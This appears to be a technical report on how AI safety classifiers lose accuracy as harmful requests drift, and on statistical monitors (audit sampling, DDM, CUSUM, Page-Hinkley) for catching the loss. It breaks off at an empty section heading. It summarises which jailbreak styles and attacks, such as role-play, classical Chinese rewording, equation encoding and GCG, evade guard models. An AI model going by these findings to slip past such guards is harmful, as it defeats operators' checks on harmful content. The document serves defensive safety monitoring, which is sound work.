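# Detecting drift in harmful requests before a safety classifier silently degrades

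## Safety classifiers, drift, and why the loss goes unseen

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text sent to or from a chatbot as harmful or acceptable. It is separate from the chatbot and checks each request before the chatbot answers, or each reply before the user sees it. Developers train it on a fixed set of labelled examples, but requests keep changing after training. Some users write jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help that a model's developers trained it to refuse. Others bring up new topics. Drift is any change over time in the requests, or in which of them count as harmful.

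Drift can cause a guard model to let through more and more content it should block, without producing any error message. Researchers who study data streams have built many drift monitors, which are procedures that track the traffic or the classifier's outputs and raise an alarm when they shift. Whether the alarm comes early enough to help, and how many false alarms come with it, depends on what has changed and what the operator can observe.

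### Scores, cut-offs and two kinds of error

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model from Meta. Each prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of each, then the conversation, then an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word is the score, which estimates how likely the text is to be harmful.

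An operator turns scores into decisions by picking a cut-off $\tau$ and blocking a request $x$ whenever its score $s(x) \ge \tau$. In *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language prompts, the cut-off is 0.43, with a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more. Commercial services also expose both the score and the decision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag along with a score for each category of harm. Kivlichan, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, presented those scores as closer than before to the true probability of a policy violation. That property holds for traffic similar to what it was checked on, but it can fail on a new kind of request.

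Two rates describe the classifier's errors, and they have different denominators:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests let through}}{\text{all harmful requests}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable requests blocked}}{\text{all acceptable requests}}.$$

Lowering the cut-off reduces the miss rate and raises the false positive rate. This report uses "false positive" only for a classifier's mistake, and "false alarm" for a drift monitor going off without good reason.

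The false positive rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. They later ran their final system alongside a month of live traffic, and it flagged 0.05%. Neither figure requires human labels. Nearly all ordinary chats are acceptable, so the share refused gives a rough ceiling on the false positive rate. To probe for misses, by contrast, the team had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the result covers only the attacks those people thought of at the time.

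### What can change

Write $x$ for the text of a request and $y$ for its correct label, with $y = 1$ for harmful. The traffic at time $t$ is a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(x) = P_t(x \mid y)\,P_t(y).$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs between times $t$ and $u$, so that $P_t(x) \neq P_u(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, users might start hiding requests for malware inside fake software manuals. This changes the mix of texts but not the right label for any given text.

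*Prior probability shift* is a change in the share of harmful requests, $P_t(y) \neq P_u(y)$, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, after a widely reported attack, twice as many people might ask how to build a weapon, in the same words as before. The number of misses would double, but the miss rate and the false positive rate would stay the same, because each is measured within one class and the requests within each class have not changed.

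*Concept drift*, in the strict sense, is a change in the correct label for a given input, so that $P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_u(y \mid x)$. In the pure case, $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, if a service that used to write campaign messages for political candidates adopts a usage policy against it, a request that was allowed before the change becomes a violation after it. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, gave the example of tax law, where the same taxpayer may stop being compliant when the law is amended.

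These cases overlap. As Webb and colleagues pointed out, $P(y)$ cannot change unless $P(x)$ or $P(y \mid x)$ changes too, since $P(y{=}1) = \sum_x P(y{=}1 \mid x)\,P(x)$. The extra weapons requests also change the mix of texts.

Researchers name types of drift inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates more than a dozen terms. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, used "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, whereas Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserved "concept shift" for a changed relation between input and label. They also found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which most authors hold fixed. So calling software a "concept drift detector" does not establish which change it can detect.

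### Where jailbreaks and new policies fit

A new jailbreak style is usually covariate shift. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) treated a malicious prompt as an exploit (the wording that fools the model) joined to a payload (the harmful question), and they assumed that $p(y \mid x)$ never changes. The assumption is reasonable because, although people have only recently begun to send such text, a careful labeller would have marked it harmful a year earlier too.

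Many authors call this "virtual" drift because the true line between harmful and acceptable requests stays where it was. The word is unfortunate for operators, because the drift can still make the classifier less accurate. The classifier has only an estimate of that line, fitted to its training examples. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-checking library, attributes the damage to inputs from regions where the model had few training examples or none. In those regions, the classifier's estimate may be badly wrong.

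The "usually" matters because the type of drift depends on what $x$ stands for. Webb and colleagues classed a new form of financial fraud as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which is consistent with Piet and colleagues because a financial record is a handful of fields and not a full text. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to another software library, gives a medical example in which a pneumonia outbreak raises the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia, although the disease produces the same symptoms as before. The same effect occurs with guard models. Suppose nearly all role-play prompts are harmless fiction until a role-play jailbreak spreads. The correct label for each full text stays the same, but the probability of harm given only that a prompt is role-play rises. Drift monitors mostly work on condensed versions of a request, such as an embedding (the list of numbers by which a model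 represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together). The same jailbreak can therefore be covariate shift in the text and concept drift in the embedding.

A new usage policy is concept drift under any definition, because the policy determines which requests are harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a change in that definition can affect a classifier's score. Its guard models have a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a set of test prompts called Aegis, the largest model reached an F1 score, a combined measure of catches and false positives with 100 as the best, of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, the order reversed, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The same model produced all four scores, but the two test sets have different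 thresholds for what is unsafe, and using the mode that fits a set less well lowers the score by around fifteen points.

Some guards take the policy as an input, so an operator can edit the rules without retraining. Llama Guard works this way, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify its own forbidden categories and sensitivity. However, editing the policy may not change the guard's verdicts. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking requests that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, switched in 36%.

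The case for a drift monitor is much stronger for new jailbreaks than for new policies, because the operator knows when a policy changed, but nobody announces a new jailbreak to the service it targets. This is fortunate, since a new policy can cause pure concept drift, which changes the correct labels but leaves the distribution of requests unchanged. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting such drift typically takes labelled data.

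### How fast the change arrives

The same framework describes a drift by its starting point $d_s$, its end point $d_e$ and its width $w = d_e - d_s$. A sudden drift has width zero: a policy takes effect at midnight, or a popular account posts a working jailbreak and thousands of people paste it within the hour. In a gradual drift the old and new kinds of traffic coexist for a while, with the new kind gaining. Webb and colleagues wrote a version of this as a mixture,

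$$P_t = (1 - f_t)\,P_{\text{old}} + f_t\,P_{\text{new}},$$

where $f_t$ rises from 0 to 1. Here $f_t$ is the mixing rate, the share of the monitored stream that consists of the new kind of request. Jailbreaks often spread along such a path. Piet and colleagues described a process of diffusion in which a few people discover a method, share it on social platforms, and others then adopt it at scale.

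The standard definition from Webb and colleagues assumes that new traffic eventually replaces the old, which fits guard models badly because a jailbreak style never replaces ordinary requests. It might level off at a thousandth of all traffic while people keep asking for help with homework and cover letters. A method that performs well when $f_t$ reaches 1 may be of little use when it stays at 0.001.

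In recurring drift, an earlier kind of traffic returns. Webb and colleagues gave the example of a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another way at work. A chatbot's traffic would plausibly have similar cycles, following weekends and school terms. These cycles are a natural source of false alarms, because the requests really do change but the classifier may still handle them well. Old jailbreaks can also recur, and a classifier that has since been retrained only on recent data may miss them. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) counted a one-off deviation, which would include a single bizarre request, as an outlier that calls for no adaptation.

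### Why nobody notices

Much of the research on drift assumes a three-step loop described by Gama and colleagues. The model makes a prediction, the true label later arrives and reveals the error, and the developers or the system then use the labelled example to update the model. Forecasting food sales fits this loop well because the sales figures arrive without anyone having to label the data. Gama and colleagues acknowledged that in some settings the labels come late or never.

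When a safety classifier misses a harmful request, no later event reveals the mistake. A user whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it. Piet and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the true label of any prompt. In their study, a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, which they could measure because they had assembled and labelled the data themselves.

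The people operators employ to check a classifier's work tend to look at the requests it flagged. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers suggests starting with the flag and then using the categories and scores for purposes such as logging and human-review queues. A queue built from flagged requests holds blocked traffic, so reviewers see false positives but not the harmful requests the classifier missed. Users may well complain when the classifier blocks an innocent question, which brings more false positives to operators' attention.

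Lenders have the reverse problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues explained that a lender finds out who defaults only among the applicants it approved, so it can count its bad loans but not the good customers it turned away. An operator who reviews only blocked requests can count the ones that were wrongly blocked, but not the harmful ones that passed. Statisticians can often correct for uneven selection by weighting each reviewed case by $1/P(s{=}1 \mid x)$, where $s = 1$ means that a case was available for review. That probability is zero for a request below the cut-off, so the weight is undefined. To find the harmful requests that passed, the operator has to send reviewers some of the passed requests too, as an audit sample.

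Reviewing uncertain cases finds only some of a classifier's errors. *BanglaVeilGuard*, for example, refers a request for review when no label has a probability above 0.55. This rule catches errors the classifier was unsure about, but misses jailbreaks the classifier confidently labels "safe".

### A service with a million requests a day

Little of the loss shows up on an ordinary dashboard. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful and 995,000 are acceptable. Its classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, and catches 95% of the harmful requests at first but 80% after drift.

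| Per day | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| All blocked requests | 14,700 | 13,950 |

Misses have quadrupled, but blocks have fallen by only 5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all requests the classifier labels correctly, has fallen from 98.98% to 98.91%.

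A small amount of new traffic can cause this loss. If the classifier still catches 95% of familiar harmful requests but only 20% of those in a new jailbreak style, its overall catch rate falls to 80% when the new style makes up a fifth of harmful requests. That is 1,000 requests a day, a mixing rate of 0.1%.

Could the operator simply watch the number of blocks? With $N$ requests, a harmful share $\pi$, a miss rate $m$ and a false positive rate $f$, the expected number is

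$$B = N\,[\,\pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi) f\,].$$

A drop of 750 in $B$ can have causes other than a failing classifier, even though it is too large to be chance. If requests were independent and nothing else changed, the day-today standard deviation would be only about 120. But with the catch rate unchanged, a fall in the harmful share from 0.5% to 0.42% produces the same 13,950 blocks, as does a fall in the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.92%. Both would be good news. Worse, a falling catch rate may not lower $B$ at all, because an attack that works tends to attract more attackers. If the harmful share rises to 0.595% while the catch rate falls to 80%, the service still blocks 14,700 requests a day but misses about 1,190 harmful ones.

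The block count is more informative at a lower false positive rate. At 0.1%, the same loss of accuracy would cut blocks from 5,745 to 4,995, or 13%, though the three ambiguities remain. In the original case, the review queue does not help much either, because the harmful share of blocked requests falls from 32% to 29%, which a reviewer would hardly notice. The clear signal is in the traffic that passed, where harmful requests rise from about one in 3,900 to about one in 990.

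## How fast guard models lose accuracy on new requests

In the example above, the classifier's catch rate fell from 95% to 80%. Measured losses range from a few percentage points over most of a year to more than fifty points between two sets of prompts. The speed of the loss matters as well as its size, because a monitor tuned to a slow decline may react too late to a sudden one.

### A slow decline over nine months

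The clearest measurement of accuracy loss over time comes from JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset that Piet and colleagues built. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries, dated from February to December 2023. The benign queries come from WildChat, and most of the jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on whether they worked.

Votes show how popular a template was, but not how often people used it, so the team had to estimate usage. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site, kept 76 reusable templates, and interpolated each template's net votes $v_i$ (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day. They then drew ten jailbreaks per day from a model with two kinds of user in equal numbers. Novices pick a template in proportion to its net votes, and experienced users pick in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. The chance of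 drawing template $i$ is therefore

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{v_i^+}{\sum_j v_j^+} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(dv_i/dt)^+}{\sum_j (dv_j/dt)^+},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks, and most of the rest came from forum posts that the team relabelled by hand. Each template without a harmful question received one of its own.

The detector was a Llama model with three billion parameters, trained on the first month and then frozen. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. PromptGuard, a much smaller ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% across the whole dataset at the same false positive rate. An operator could therefore miss more jailbreaks by choosing a poorly matched guard than by going nine months without retraining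 a well-matched one.

If all 5,000 daily harmful requests in the earlier example were jailbreaks of this kind, misses would grow from 10 to 275 a day over nine months. The daily count would rise by about one each day, so no week would look much worse than the one before.

The study used only handwritten jailbreaks from 2023 that fit in a single message and work with any harmful question. It also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so it measured decay when nobody was trying to beat that particular guard. Someone who can probe a guard and adjust the wording could plausibly make it fail much faster.

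The way the team built the dataset also limits its use for designing a monitor. Interpolating votes between archived copies smooths out sudden changes. The team also discarded each template's votes from before its peak day and treated that day as its first appearance. This removes the early period when only a few people use a new jailbreak, which is when an alarm would be most useful. About one query in six is a jailbreak, a far higher share than most services would receive. With roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, a miss rate of 5.5% is about 21 misses, which might come from a handful of templates. The dataset is better evidence of how much accuracy a frozen detector loses than of how hard the loss is to notice.

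### Sudden losses on unfamiliar attacks

The same study found a much steeper loss on two attacks absent from its main dataset. Piet and colleagues generated 2,800 prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for text that defeats a model. A version of the detector retrained every week caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts, compared with over 99% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset. If such an attack reached a live service, the detector would miss most of its prompts immediately, without a gradual decline first.

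Ready-made guards also do badly on some unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented the request as part of professional work, such as a security audit or a research project. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

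Those figures are accuracies, and the two sets have different mixes. By Young's totals, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 acceptable ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 acceptable. A guard that rarely blocks anything would score much better on the public set even if it were equally poor at catching harm in both. Working back from the published rates gives the share of harmful prompts each guard caught:

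| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges account for uncertainty about how each guard classified the ten acceptable new prompts. Qwen3Guard did lose a very large amount of accuracy. LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and acceptable prompts, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

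The cause of Qwen3Guard's loss is less clear. Its developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts or similar ones, but Young acknowledged that the data cannot distinguish this from a difference in style or a lack of ability. The new prompts are also few, with a margin of error of about eight points, and the study's team wrote them in styles it expected to succeed. Some labels are debatable too. In one example, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for accessing the vendor database, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should answer.

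Holding out whole datasets is a more systematic test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes on them. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Fomin measured ROC-AUC (AUC for short), the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the combined AUC was 0.912. On three other models, AUC dropped by between 0.080 and 0.165.

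Part of the explanation may be that a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so knowing the source often reveals whether a prompt is harmful. However, removing some dataset-specific features barely changed the result, and Fomin did not claim to have found the cause.

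The loss varied widely between datasets, from 1 to 25 points of accuracy among the six with their own test splits. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. An operator could hardly have predicted that difference. On emails from the energy company Enron, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. False positives could therefore jump when a service starts receiving a new kind of ordinary document, even without any new attack.

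### Six threats from live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese security company Sangfor, describes a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that the company put into commercial use on 30 March 2026. Over the next two months, Sangfor identified 15 threats that required an update, or about one every four days. The team released test sets for six of these threats, which it found through sources such as customer reports and its own security staff.

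Three of the six are new in form and express familiar harmful requests in unusual language. One rewrites the request in classical Chinese, one asks the model to play a character, and one encodes the request as a system of equations. The other three are new in content. They look like ordinary text but concern harms the guard had not learned: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

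The table gives F1 scores for Sangfor's original guard and three static guards, which nobody updated for these threats. The score is $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ counts harmful requests caught, $FP$ acceptable ones blocked and $FN$ harmful ones missed. A guard that blocked everything would therefore still get a respectable score, which the last column gives, calculated from the size of each set.

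| Threat | Sangfor, original | Qwen3Guard-8B | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | LlamaGuard-3-8B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New form* | | | | | |
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 59.5 | 69.8 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 79.7 |
| Equations | 58.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 52.2 | 62.4 |
| *New content* | | | | | |
| Territorial claims | 21.6 | 21.2 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous advice | 61.0 | 55.4 | 88.8 | 66.7 | 82.1 |
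| Gambling | 52.4 | 63.2 | 84.2 | 28.8 | 64.2 |

Qwen3Guard-8B averages 86 on the new forms and 47 on the new content. Strange wording may itself lead a guard to flag a request, and a plain question about betting lacks that cue. Ming and colleagues reported error rates for two of the threats that fit this explanation. Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of acceptable ones. It caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. A monitor that looked only for missed harmful requests would have found few in role-play, where the main problem was false positives.

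The division between form and content does not hold for every guard. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did well on dangerous advice and gambling, so at least one other guard could already handle content that was new to Sangfor's. Most of its remaining weakness on content comes from the territorial set, where no static guard scored above 27.1. One harmful example in that set is a question about the chilli paste in Chongqing's hot pot that assumes the Chinese city belongs to South Korea. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, and a guard trained on a different policy would not be expected to block that question. LlamaGuard's score of 0.9 on the set probably reflects a difference in policy more than a failure to recognise harm. Ming and colleagues also pointed out that LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma focus on English, while this traffic mixes Chinese and English.

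The test sets are harder than ordinary traffic. The team said they consisted of the deployed guard's mistakes, plus some acceptable requests that staff wrote to fill gaps. That description cannot be complete, because the guard caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play requests, but choosing requests the guard had misjudged would still lower scores.

Even within one style of jailbreak, a guard that handles casual requests may miss more than half of the optimised ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had an $F_1$ score of 93.4 on classical Chinese requests from Sangfor's traffic, but 61.1 on a set that the team produced with CC-BOS, a published attack that searches for effective classical Chinese wording. The CC-BOS set contains only harmful requests, so false positives are impossible and the catch rate $r$ follows from $F_1 = 2r/(1+r)$, which gives 44%.

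### From a gap between test sets to a loss over time

Of these studies, only JailbreaksOverTime follows a frozen detector through dated data. The others compare kinds of request, and a comparison of that sort gives only half of what an operator needs. Let $m_k$ be the classifier's miss rate on harmful requests of kind $k$, and $q_k(t)$ the share of harmful requests that are of that kind at time $t$. The overall miss rate is

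$$m(t) = \sum_k q_k(t)\,m_k.$$

A gap between two test sets is a difference between two values of $m_k$. It shows how much worse a guard model could do if traffic moved from one kind to the other, but not whether or how fast that would happen, which depends on $q_k(t)$. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B missed about 10% of Young's public harmful prompts and about two thirds of the new ones. If prompts like the new ones grew to 5% of harmful requests, the overall miss rate would rise from 10% to about 13%. In the earlier example service, that 5% would be 250 requests a day, a mixing rate of 0.025%.

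The same overall loss can also have different causes. The rise of 5.3 points in JailbreaksOverTime could come from a single new style that made up about 5% of jailbreaks and that the detector always missed, or from every jailbreak becoming slightly harder to recognise. The first would leave a distinct group of similar texts for a monitor to find, but the second might not.

A gap in accuracy also doesn't prove that anything has changed. Ming and colleagues called role-play one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, so Sangfor's guard may have handled it badly since launch. A drift monitor compares recent traffic with a reference window, so it would miss this weakness if people were already sending role-play prompts at the same rate during that window. Testing the guard before launch can find it.

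### When the operator updates its own model

A guard can also lose accuracy while the requests stay the same. This can happen when a guard uses another model's activations or embeddings as input, because updating that model changes those inputs. A guard that reads only the text, such as Llama Guard, does not have this problem when the operator replaces the chatbot.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. With noise of size 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. This happens because random noise can push a score well past the decision boundary, turning a confident right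 answer into a confident wrong one. An operator watching average confidence could easily underestimate the damage.

The paper describes this noise as a drift of about one degree, which would mean that classifiers fail after a tiny change. That figure is wrong for the noise the paper defines. Each embedding $z$ has length 1 and $d$ coordinates, and the noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent random amount of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$ to every coordinate. The total length of the noise is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In high dimensions it is also almost perpendicular to $z$, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is

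$$\theta \approx \arctan(\sigma\sqrt{d}).$$

The embeddings have 896 or 1,024 coordinates, so $\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 0.60$ or $0.64$, and the angle is 31 or 33 degrees. An angle of one degree would be correct only if 0.02 were the length of the whole disturbance.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried a disturbance of that second type, adding one fixed vector to every embedding. They reported that AUC fell to around chance for the largest vectors they tested, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. This shift changes all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount, so the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, should stay nearly the same.

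Real updates can move embeddings about as far as the corrected angle suggests, but with much less harm to the ranking than simulated noise causes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. In the later models, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and training on another model's reasoning had moved the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees. Yet AUC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is probably because a real update tends to move similar texts together, whereas simulated noise moves each text in its own random direction and scrambles their order.

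A guard can stop working even when its AUC is stable, because AUC ignores the cut-off. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze both the probe and the cut-off, and ran them on 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 comparisons. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, a routine update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model, the false positive rate fell to less than a tenth of its former level and the catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

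Model updates can also change the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes under twelve kinds of update, including fine-tuning and storing the model's weights at lower precision.

According to Shire and Kim's summary, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that fine-tuning often made probes stale. A probe counted as stale if its AUC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's own 18 comparisons met either criterion, including the one in which the probe began to miss nearly two thirds of harmful prompts.

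## Tracking errors with a labelled sample

An operator can check directly whether a guard model is getting worse by labelling some of the traffic and counting the model's mistakes. Most classic drift detectors take as input a sequence $e_1, e_2, \dots$, where $e_i$ is 1 if the model misclassified labelled request $i$ and 0 if it was right. They differ in how they decide that there are too many 1s. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into statistical process control (such as DDM), sequential analysis (such as the Page-Hinkley test) and monitoring of distributions (such as ADWIN).

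Some of these detectors don't suit a guard model, because its operator has to pay for labels and may need reviewers to read thousands of requests to find a single harmful one that the model missed.

### Counting misses among passed requests

A random sample of all requests is poorly suited to detecting a fall in the catch rate, because most of the errors in it are false positives. In the earlier example service, where the catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, the operator would need about 160,000 labels for the rise in the overall error rate to reach three standard deviations. Auditing only the requests that passed makes more sense, because the harmful share of those requests roughly quadruples after the same fall.

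Suppose reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen passed requests a day, which at a minute each is about 17 hours of work. They should find 1.8 misses a week before the decline and 7.1 after. The weekly number $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, so

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!},$$

which is about 1% for $\lambda = 1.8$ and 71% for $\lambda = 7.1$. An alarm at six or more misses would therefore be false about once in two years, and would catch the decline in its first week about 71% of the time. By the end of that week the classifier has let through 7,000 harmful requests instead of the usual 1,750.

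Slow declines are harder to detect. In this service, the nine-month decline that Piet and colleagues measured would raise misses from 10 a day to 275. Even at the end, reviewers would find only about two misses a week, so an alarm set at six a week would hardly ever go off. An alarm set at two or more would be better, because its chance of going off in a given week would rise from 0.2% at the start to 58% at the end. But an operator could safely use that threshold only if they knew that the initial miss rate was so low.

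### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed the drift detection method, or DDM. After $i$ labels it computes the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation,

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. There are two levels:

$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{alarm: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}.$$

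After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again after a warning, the system does nothing.

For example, a classifier makes 25 errors in its first 500 labelled requests, so $p = 0.05$ and $s \approx 0.0097$. If that is the lowest point so far, the warning level is 0.069 and the alarm level is 0.079. If the classifier then gets one request in five wrong, the warning comes after about 30 more labels and the alarm after about 70.

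DDM does not work on the audit sample. The paper's approximation requires more than 30 examples, which is reasonable for its artificial test streams, where each class supplied half the examples. But the first 30 audited requests have a 99% chance of containing no misses. In that case, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ are both zero, so the alarm level is zero and the first miss triggers an alarm, even though reviewers find a miss about every four days when nothing is wrong.

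The operator can avoid this by waiting longer before recording a minimum, for instance until 20,000 labels have produced about five misses. A second problem is that DDM raises the alarm later the longer the guard has worked well, because $p_i$ averages over everything since the start. If the lowest point comes after 30 stable days with 8 misses, DDM needs about 10 days at one miss a day to reach the alarm level. If it comes after 300 stable days with 76 misses, DDM needs about 25 days at the same rate.

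### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this dilution by discarding the good past. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. Let $x_t$ be the number of misses that reviewers find on day $t$. Starting from $g_0 = 0$,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

and the alarm goes off when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ lies between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. For Poisson counts with means $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, the best choice is $k = (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)/\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$. With 0.25 misses a day before the decline and 1.01 after, this gives 0.55, which rounds to 0.5 for convenience.

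The Page-Hinkley test replaces the known normal rate with the average so far, $\bar{x}_t$:

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm when } m_T - \min_{t \le T} m_t \ge h.$$

If $\bar{x}_t$ were fixed at the normal rate, the two tests would be identical, with $k$ equal to that rate plus $\delta$.

The table shows both tests over the first nine days of a decline. Both start from zero, with $h = 4$. The Page-Hinkley column assumes 7 misses in the previous 28 days and $\delta = 0.25$, so both tests begin with an allowance of about 0.5.

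| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | **4.0** |
| Page-Hinkley | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

CUSUM raises its alarm on day 9. The weekly count would have found five misses in the first seven days, one too few for an alarm, and the operator would have waited until day 14 for the next total. Page-Hinkley is still short of the threshold because the new misses have raised its average from 0.25 to 0.41. It could miss a slow enough decline entirely because the average would rise along with the misses, so a fixed baseline is safer when the operator has a good one.

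On average, the gain from CUSUM is modest. If the counts are Poisson, this version gives a false alarm about once every 890 days and catches the decline after about 8 days. The weekly rule gives a false alarm about once every 715 days and takes about 10 days to catch the decline, even if the decline starts at the beginning of a week. CUSUM's performance also depends on the operator's guess about the size of the change. If misses only doubled, to one every two days, the expected daily excess over $k$ would be close to zero and the alarm could take much longer.

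### ADWIN

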